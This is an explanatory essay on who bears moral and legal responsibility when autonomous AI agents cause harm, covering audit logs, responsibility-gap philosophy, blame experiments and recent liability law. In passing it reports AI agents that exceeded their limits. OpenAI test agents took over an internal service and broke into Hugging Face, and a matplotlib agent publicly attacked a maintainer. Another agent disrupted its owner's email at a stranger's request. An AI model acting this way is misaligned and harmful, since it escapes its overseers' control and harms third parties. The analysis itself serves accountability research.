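In all these cases, investigators worked from records that nobody had designed for the purpose. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that programmers keep logs to find bugs. An ordinary log doesn't prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. Having an AI system read such logs is not yet a reliable remedy. On one benchmark that Du and Chen cite, the best such methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 per cent of the time, and the step where the failure occurred only 14.2 per cent of the time.

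Du and Chen propose a system called Audita, mainly for fleets of robots. Each agent signs its messages with a digital key and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The messages go into a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident, Audita reruns the events with a message removed to see whether the harm still occurs.

Removing one message at a time can miss a cause. Suppose two agents each order a robot arm to move, and the arm hits a worker. Either order alone would have moved the arm, so removing just one wouldn't prevent the accident, and a test that stopped there would clear both agents. Audita also tries removing both orders together, which does prevent the accident. It gives each agent a score of 1 ÷ 2 because it had to remove two orders. The score measures causal involvement, and Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a rule that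 applied to it.

The agents on OpenAI's message board developed part of this scheme themselves. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, and agents then began to sign their messages. METR counted at least 19 agents with keys and 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Audita's guarantees hold only if agents influence one another solely through the channel it records. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that nobody had intended as a channel, so a signed record of their official messages would have missed most of the conversation. Exact reruns require control over the model and its environment, so Audita can provide only statistical evidence when the model runs on another company's servers.

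The matplotlib agent would be an easier case. A complete, signed record of what it received would show whether its operator had asked for the attack on Shambaugh. To find out whether some general instruction had made an attack likely, investigators would have to change that instruction, reject the agent's code many more times, and count how often it wrote another angry post.

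## Is anyone responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw?

Even if investigators established that the matplotlib agent's operator had neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor made one likely, they would still have to decide whether he deserved blame for it.

Philosophers disagree about exactly when a person is morally responsible for something, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow from their actions, and acted freely. Someone who launches an unpredictable machine usually acts freely and has some influence on what happens. The dispute is over whether they knew enough and had enough influence to be responsible.

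### The argument for a gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible is the one that Matthias put forward in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. It has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the maker answers when it doesn't.
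3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can describe its behaviour in advance.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict the machine well enough to control it.

Holding either of them responsible would therefore be unfair. Matthias thought society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up, and would have to change its moral practices and laws instead.

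The manual doesn't have to be written down. Everybody knows how a candle works, so someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

Matthias accepted that sometimes nobody is to blame even when the machine involved doesn't learn. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician, and society would bear the loss. He worried that learning machines would make cases like this much more common.

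### The executive on the 34th floor

Matthias's most useful example is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic. If a conference takes over floor 34 for a week, idle lifts learn to wait there, and afterwards they have to learn to stop. They learn by trial and error, so they can't avoid all mistakes. One day the system leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The maker says it could not have predicted or prevented the wait, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation.

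The maker may still have known how often such a failure would happen. Suppose trials had shown that one call in a million waits more than 20 minutes. In a building with 5,000 calls a day, that is one call every 200 days. The maker can't predict who will be stranded or when, but it knows that somebody will be about twice a year. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But if a brewery knew that one bottle in a million contained broken glass, we would expect it to do something about the glass even though it couldn't name the customer who would swallow it.

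The maker also has more control than the argument implies. Although it can't choose what the lifts learn, it can limit what they do as a result. A fixed rule could override the learned settings and send the nearest working lift to any call that had waited five minutes. With that rule, the executive would have reached his meeting on time, even though the lifts' movements would have been no easier to predict.

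The premise about the manual is also weak, because a manual can pass on a risk without describing every movement. If it warns of occasional long waits and explains how to switch the learning off, a building manager who leaves it on has accepted the risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative, because sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower can't work optimally unless they keep learning. But they could presumably still work without learning, with somewhat longer waits on average, so someone chose to risk a few very long waits in exchange for a shorter average.

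The premise about learning is true of the lifts but not of many current AI systems, whose developers stop adjusting the weights before release. The argument still applies to those developers, because it depends only on unpredictability. A model whose weights don't change can still give bad advice in situations its developers didn't foresee, such as when a user is bored on a fishing trip.

The maker might have run the trials, set the five-minute limit and written the warning, and the manager might have followed the manual, yet an unlikely combination of a fire drill and a conference could still have stranded the executive. Matthias would then be right that nobody deserved blame. But that would be an accident like the one on Mars, and people have always had accidents. To show that learning machines make such accidents common enough to threaten ordinary morality, Matthias would need figures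 on how often they happen, and he offers only examples.

### Weapons and child soldiers

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. A weapon that chooses its own targets might bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, the officer who sent it did not pick the target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

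Robert Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear responsibility, and concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. An officer who gives a child a gun knows that the child may kill civilians and may be impossible to stop. Most people would hold the officer responsible for those deaths, and Lauwaert and Oimann see no good reason to treat a commander who sends an autonomous weapon differently.

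Some philosophers argue that people can be responsible for what they no longer control if they gave up control knowingly. One example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She can't steer during the seizure, but she knew it might happen and chose to drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier moment when the person knew the risk and could still choose.

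Sparrow's own conclusion gives tracing some support. If it is wrong to send out a weapon because nobody could answer for the deaths it causes, then an officer who sends one anyway has done wrong, and we can blame him for at least that.

Tracing is less convincing when the harm is of an unfamiliar kind. The driver had reason to fear the sort of accident her seizure caused, but the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code had no such reason to expect it to recommend a hitman. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so the dispute is largely about how precisely someone has to foresee them. If it is enough to foresee that something may go wrong, anyone who tries anything new is responsible for everything that follows. If the person must foresee the particular event, even the driver isn't responsible, because she didn't know which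 cyclist she would hit. A sensible standard between these two is whether a careful person in that position would have taken precautions against this kind of harm.

It also matters whose decision we trace the harm to. Lauwaert and Oimann consider the user the most obvious culprit, whether that is the commander who deploys the weapon or the occupant of the self-driving car. That is plausible for the commander, but the car's occupant may know far less than the manufacturer about when the car fails, and may have chosen it because the manufacturer said it was safe.

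### Duties that come with a job

Another reply bases responsibility on a person's role. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He defends the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology.

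Many jobs already carry duties of this kind. A teacher has to keep a classroom safe, and a scientist who works with poisons has to check the glassware. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that unpredictability makes such duties heavier, because developers who can't tell what a system will decide have more reason than other designers to think about what could go wrong.

An advantage of this approach is that people know what to do before anyone has established fault. A ship's captain has to look after the passengers when the ship runs aground, even if the chart was wrong. But a captain who has done everything the job requires isn't to blame for the grounding. A role can settle who must respond to a harm without making that person guilty of it, though this is fair only if the person has the time and authority to respond.

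### Too many people to blame

Sometimes nobody seems to be to blame because so many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also thought that people escape responsibility by treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

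The Therac-25 radiation machine is a standard example. It overdosed six patients, three of whom later died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed screen and poor investigation of the early reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who studied the accidents in detail, found it hard to blame any one person.

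When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had slept while the doors stood open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that this was not a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was deciding how responsible each one was. They also distinguish a gap from a case in which someone is responsible but nobody can find them, as when a stranger drops the chewing gum that sticks to your shoe.

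When many people contribute to a harm, there can be a real gap in responsibility for it. Suppose ten engineers each approve a slightly looser safety margin. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they make the machine dangerous. None of the ten is to blame for their own step. Someone may be to blame for not checking the combined effect, but only if checking it was their job.

AI agents increase the number of parties who might be responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent disrupted its owner's email arrangements at someone else's request. The researchers leave open whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who let the agent run any command, or the company that trained the model. But at least two of these people could have prevented the damage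 with ordinary precautions, so this case looks much more like the ferry than the vehicle on Mars.

### Four kinds of gap

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four problems, which they define as follows.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can create a gap |
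|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | A self-driving system causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor can't explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Explaining official actions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system, which citizens find harder to scrutinise |
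| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Engineers or managers consider only a system's technical benefits |

Only culpability depends directly on foresight. The doctor can't see how the program reached its answer, and that would still be true if the program were always right, though she can at least explain why she trusted it. The citizens' problem comes from outsourcing, and the engineers' from a lack of awareness, ability or motivation. All these gaps could therefore exist with a perfectly predictable system, and unpredictability doesn't necessarily create them.

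Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think gaps in culpability are worth worrying about. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. A public with no proper target for its anger may also look for a scapegoat.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who warn of such gaps to explain more clearly when they occur and why they would be bad. He finds neither the worry about consequences nor Sparrow's worry about just war compelling. His scepticism has some merit. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, and people don't regard that as a gap in morality. Insurance can compensate victims without anyone having to find a culprit, and a company that has to pay for every accident has a reason to prevent accidents whether or not anyone blames it.

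The comparison with earthquakes overlooks that people choose to use programs and make money from them. A patient whom a program has wrongly diagnosed with cancer will probably want to know why the hospital was using it, and paying her compensation wouldn't explain that. The hospital can explain its decision even if nobody there deserves blame, so Königs could be right about culpability without excusing anyone from giving an explanation.

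### Only people, or machines as well?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". Sarma argues that a system can answer to norms only if it treats some limits as absolute and can stop when it is about to cross one. Language models trained on human feedback can't do this, Sarma claims, because their training reduces every value to a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 101, the system will sacrifice accuracy. On this view, such a system can bear no responsibility, so people bear all of it. Designers are responsible for how they built the system, deployers for where and under what pressure they use it, and operators for checking its output.

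The technical premise is doubtful. Training does select weights by their score, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin showed that the resulting system need not pursue whatever earned the score. The larger problem is that responsibility need not fall on anyone. A falling rock can't answer to norms, but that doesn't make a person responsible for every falling rock. Matthias argued that the people involved lacked enough control to deserve blame, and showing that the machine can't be blamed either doesn't give them that control. Sarma does refute anyone who tries to excuse a company by blaming its software.

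Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, propose almost the opposite in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They suggest treating it as maritime law treats a ship whose owners are out of reach. A court can seize the ship itself without anyone having to believe that it is conscious, and can sell it to pay the claim if nobody comes to defend it.

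In the same way, Leibo and colleagues argue, a society could give an agent some of a person's rights and duties without the others, such as a duty to pay compensation without a right to vote. Agents might have to register and keep money in reserve. Roman slave owners similarly sometimes gave a slave a separate fund to trade with, which also capped what the owner could lose. If an agent did harm, the authorities could take its money or withdraw its right to operate. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent might evade these penalties by copying itself and obtaining new credentials.

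Their plan addresses a different problem from Matthias's. The dead owner chose to launch something that could outlive him, so the decision can be traced to him, but he is beyond reach, like the stranger with the chewing gum. Seizing the agent's money would help the victim, but it wouldn't show that the agent deserved to lose it, any more than selling the ship shows that the ship deserved to be sold. It could also backfire, because a living owner who expected victims to claim only against the agent would have good reason to keep its account nearly empty and his own name off the paperwork.

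### Whom people actually blame

How people assign blame is an empirical question, separate from the philosophical question of who deserves it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts lead to financial losses, then rated how much each party caused the outcome and how much it was to blame. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100.

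In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that the system had decided to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 159 people and changed who had chosen what.

| What the story said | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
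| The user chose the goal and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The last two rows are almost the same. Once the AI had chosen the crime, it hardly mattered to participants whether it had also chosen its own goal, although philosophers often treat choosing one's own goals as the mark of real autonomy. Participants still gave the user a fair amount of blame for a crime the user had neither requested nor wanted.

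In the third experiment, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave the person an average blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

The fourth experiment added a developer, who had either skipped the safety tests or found the danger and released the system anyway. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. They rated the user lower than participants in the second experiment had, especially when the user had asked only for money, but rated the AI about the same. They did not excuse the developer even though its product had acted by itself, contrary to what a simple version of the responsibility gap would lead us to expect.

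In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 in the second experiment to 28, although the user had done nothing different. If that result is reliable, a company could reduce the blame placed on its customers just by describing its product in more detail. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the later group was nearly eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

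All five experiments used the same kind of crime, and participants learned from the stories exactly who had decided what. People who hear about a real accident rarely know that.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. She compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the people inside.

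One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and made the accident worse. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at that height because the automation normally did it.

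Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they show that blame can fall in this way, not how often it does. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't take all of the blame, since the presidential commission also criticised their training and the regulator. Still, the same pattern is easy to find elsewhere. One of the Therac-25's operators testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety, and so she missed the one that mattered. She was the last person who could have prevented an overdose, but she had learned to ignore the warnings because of how other people had designed the machine.

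This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which participants blamed users less once a developer was mentioned. The most likely explanation is that participants knew what the developer had done. After a real accident, everyone can see what the pilot did in the last four minutes, while the decisions about training and design are in company files. If so, full records would protect operators as well as help investigators.

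It also suggests caution about the common advice to keep a human in charge of every automated system. Sarma expects employers to keep giving the people who check AI output more to read and less time to read it. An employee who must approve 400 reports by five o'clock has a duty to check them but no real power to do so. If a mistake gets through, we should trace it to whoever set the quota.

### What unpredictability excuses

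Failing to foresee a machine's behaviour can excuse someone from blame for the harm it does, but only if a careful person in their position would not have guarded against that kind of harm. The excuse weakens as people gain experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm in the early days of the internet and was surprised by how fast it spread. Whether he was negligent is debatable, because hardly anyone had experience of worms then, but nobody could offer the same defence today. The excuse can also weaken within days. OpenAI could not have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But before it resumed the tests, it had already caught agents taking over an internal service, so it had good reason to expect that they might look for another way out.

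People who use a machine they can't predict are still responsible for deciding to use it, because they knew, or could have found out, that it was unpredictable. They can be blamed for skipping tests, leaving out limits or letting the machine run where a mistake would be disastrous. Whether or not they could have foreseen its behaviour, they also have a duty to explain why they used it, help the people it harmed, and find out what went wrong before they switch it on again.

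The answerability claim therefore holds in most cases called responsibility gaps, though people are often answerable for a different act from the one that caused the harm. It fails, at least as a claim about blame, when people took every reasonable precaution and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. In those cases, it is better to admit that nobody is to blame than to blame the nearest operator.

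The man who launched the matplotlib agent may well not have expected it to attack anyone by name, but a careful person would have expected an unsupervised program to publish something unpleasant sooner or later. He also apologised to Shambaugh, which he could do without having foreseen anything.

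## Does the law accept a machine's autonomy as a defence?

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has excluded the defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, known as AB 316 after the bill that introduced it, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. That could mean the company that trained a model, a firm that fine-tuned it, or a shopkeeper who put it on his website. If Scott Shambaugh had sued the man who launched the matplotlib agent in a California court, the man could not have defended himself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

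In the press release *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. In an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, a law firm adds that AB 316 does not create strict liability, which is liability without fault.

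Suppose a hotel lets an AI agent run its bookings, email and door locks. One night the agent unlocks the back door for a delivery it has made up, and a thief walks in and takes a guest's laptop. The hotel can't defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to unlock the door. It can argue that the thief had a copied key and would have got in anyway, that nobody could have expected the agent to make up a delivery, or that the agent's seller had hidden reports of similar errors.

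The second of these arguments is very close to the forbidden one. A competent lawyer will replace "the agent acted autonomously" with "nobody could have foreseen what the agent did", which is the argument Matthias made in 2004. AB 316 therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap he described, but it does change what the hotel has to explain. Anyone can say of any agent that it acted by itself, but a hotel that says it couldn't have foreseen what the agent did can expect questions about what it tested, what it knew and what it had read in the manual.

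### Reasonable care

Most people who sue over an agent's behaviour will probably claim negligence. According to an analysis of AB 316 for the California Legislature, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Developers and users are liable if their oversight or deployment of an AI system falls below a reasonable standard. A court can decide these questions without asking whether the system has a mind.

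The hotel's guest would have a good case if testing had shown the agent inventing one delivery in every thousand and the hotel had connected it to the locks anyway. Her case would be weaker if the hotel had tested the agent at length without trouble and required a porter's approval to open the back door after midnight, but the porter had approved the delivery without looking. In both cases the agent's independence is part of the evidence, because the more an agent can do unsupervised, the more a careful owner would limit what it can reach. Mondaq's article makes the same point to defendants, who will gain less by pointing to the machine's autonomy than by showing how they restricted its authority.

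What counts as foreseeable also changes. Experts cited by The Indian Express think that as agents break into more companies' systems, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that the next break-in was foreseeable. A developer that lost control of its agents in 2027 could hardly claim that such incidents were unknown.

But victims can only use these rules if they sue. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI over the July breach. A negligence case also requires evidence of what happened inside the defendant's company, which victims usually don't have.

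### Defective products

A victim who can't prove carelessness may still be able to prove that a product was defective. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. EU countries must bring their own laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the directive applies to products that reach the market after that date.

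Under the directive, a product is defective if it fails to provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This contradicts Matthias's view that it would be unfair to blame the maker of the lifts in the office tower. A maker who sells lifts that keep learning has to make sure they don't learn anything dangerous.

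The executive stranded on the 34th floor would still get no compensation, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a missed meeting. He could claim if the lifts had learned to close their doors too early and broken his wrist.

One defence based on foreseeability lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Individual countries may restrict this defence. It is hard to prove because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company expected. Nobody is known to have predicted that training a model on insecure code would lead it to recommend hitmen, but anyone could have discovered this by asking the trained model a few questions unrelated to code, so a company that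 sold such a model would probably lose.

The directive also allows a court to presume that a product is defective if its complexity would make a defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

American law is less settled because courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died after using a chatbot sued the company that ran it. A federal court in Florida allowed several of her claims to proceed, including claims about the chatbot's design and humanlike features, but it has not ruled that the chatbot was defective. According to Mondaq's article, the court allowed the claims without adopting any general doctrine about whether machines have intentions.

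### Contracts between programs

People have made contracts through computers for decades, and courts have had to decide what happens when one side says it never meant to agree. American states have mostly accepted that a program can bind its user even if no person looked at the deal. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that this follows from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. If a hotel's AI agent orders 400 pillows, the hotel has probably bought them.

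The question is harder when a contract's validity depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, both sides used trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 an oversight by its staff cut its program off from outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known about it.

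Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer who had written its software knew or believed when he wrote it, allowing for anything he learned before the trades. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the program detected too few other orders. The majority found that, when he set that price, he did not believe that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and in his view such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

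The majority's method is a legal version of Samuel's view that a program has only the intentions its programmer gave it. It worked in this case because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and because a person had typed in the number 10. The shop program learned to triple prices without anyone typing in a 3, so a judge who examined its designer's state of mind would find no belief about the bills it produced. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on how the price would look to a sensible person afterwards.

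A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simpler case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

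The tribunal decided *Moffatt* on negligent misrepresentation, though lawyers often discuss it alongside contract cases. The question was therefore again whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The airline knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, so we can't infer much from this small precedent about an agent that does something its owner had no particular reason to check.

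### Crimes that require intent

Autonomy is a much harder problem in criminal law, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The case of a user who tells an agent to rob a bank is straightforward. English law already treats someone who tricks an unknowing courier into delivering poison as the poisoner, and a person who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime has no better defence.

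Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the user who asked an AI agent for something legal. Agents can already hire people through websites such as RentAHuman, where one advertised for someone to bring its owner a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Suppose an agent instructed to make money pays one stranger to photograph a warehouse and another to collect a parcel from it, and the parcel turns out to be stolen. The strangers thought they were doing odd jobs, the user never asked for a theft, and the agent, which made the plan, cannot in law have a guilty mind.

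Krook's proposed remedies include strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. There is a reasonable case for fining developers, since they can spread the cost and change the product. Convicting the man who collected the parcel seems worse than leaving the gap open, unless "common knowledge" means he should have suspected something.

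Hacking laws raise the same problem. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

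### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, under this Act and a similar Californian one. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and complained that the assistant did not identify itself. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which appealed.

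Stockopedia reports that John Hinderaker, one of the appeal judges, asked the lawyers, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" On 4 August 2026, he and two colleagues on the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction without having to answer the question. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

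That ruled out the assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but Perplexity might still have done so. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant took screenshots in the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back directions. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, communicated with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

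The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Amazon were right, ordinary shoppers might be guilty of conspiracy for asking an assistant to buy batteries.

This case was easy in one respect, because the assistant did the shopping its users had asked it to do. No user had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The National Law Review lists facts that could lead to a different result, such as a provider's own servers contacting the other company directly, or an agent acting without a specific instruction from a user. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit both, so a court might well find that OpenAI had accessed those computers. But the access must also be intentional, and OpenAI had told its agents to use only the flaw specified for each task. According to several law firms cited by The Indian Express,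 no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

A court may soon have to decide this question. Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model. These facts show that it took the problem seriously afterwards, but not that it took enough care beforehand. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright links that case to consumer protection law, which concerns unfair practices and what the company told the public, and doesn't require a finding that anyone intended to hack.

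Amazon has tried a similar change of approach. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. But the court had said that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. By then it had also blocked Muse, a Meta shopping agent, and was telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. A company that sues for breach of contract generally doesn't have to prove that the breach was intentional.

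This has partly worked. On 1 December a federal judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant's use on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Constructing an intention

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, think courts can deal with intent without changing much. In a white paper that Mondaq's article summarises, they argue that the puzzle about autonomy goes away "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Judges have never been able to observe intentions directly, so they infer them from conduct. They also attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds.

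Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: how far the system's actions went beyond what a person had directed.
- *Goal persistence*: whether it kept pursuing an objective in spite of obstacles.
- *Inducement of reliance*: whether its designers built it to win people's trust or emotional attachment.
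- *Opacity*: whether anyone, including its makers, can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- *Deployment context*: whether it works in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

A court would treat the system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. It would then assign responsibility for the conduct to a developer, an operator or someone else.

Goal persistence is the most convincing factor, because we already use it to judge people. Someone who tries forty locked doors is less likely to be lost than someone who tries one, and is probably looking for a way in. This factor would weigh against OpenAI's agents, which found another route to the internet within a day or so of losing the first.

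A machine's opacity is weak evidence that anyone intended what it did. Nobody can explain why a lottery drum produced a 7, but that is no reason to think anyone intended a 7. Opacity makes more sense as a policy reason for holding companies responsible, since doing so discourages them from profiting by building things they can't explain.

Under the first factor, the further the agent strays from its instructions, the stronger the case for calling its conduct intentional. If responsibility then passes to a person, someone who asked for nothing of the kind more readily becomes liable for an intentional act. That may be acceptable when deciding who should compensate a victim, but it is much harder to accept when somebody could go to prison. The comparison with corporations doesn't remove the difficulty, because when a court says that a company intended a fraud, an employee usually intended it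 too.

The five factors are only a proposal, and no court has adopted them as a test.

### The law of dogs

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a model that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center drew from medieval England. They sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

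| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: a free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with nobody in charge |

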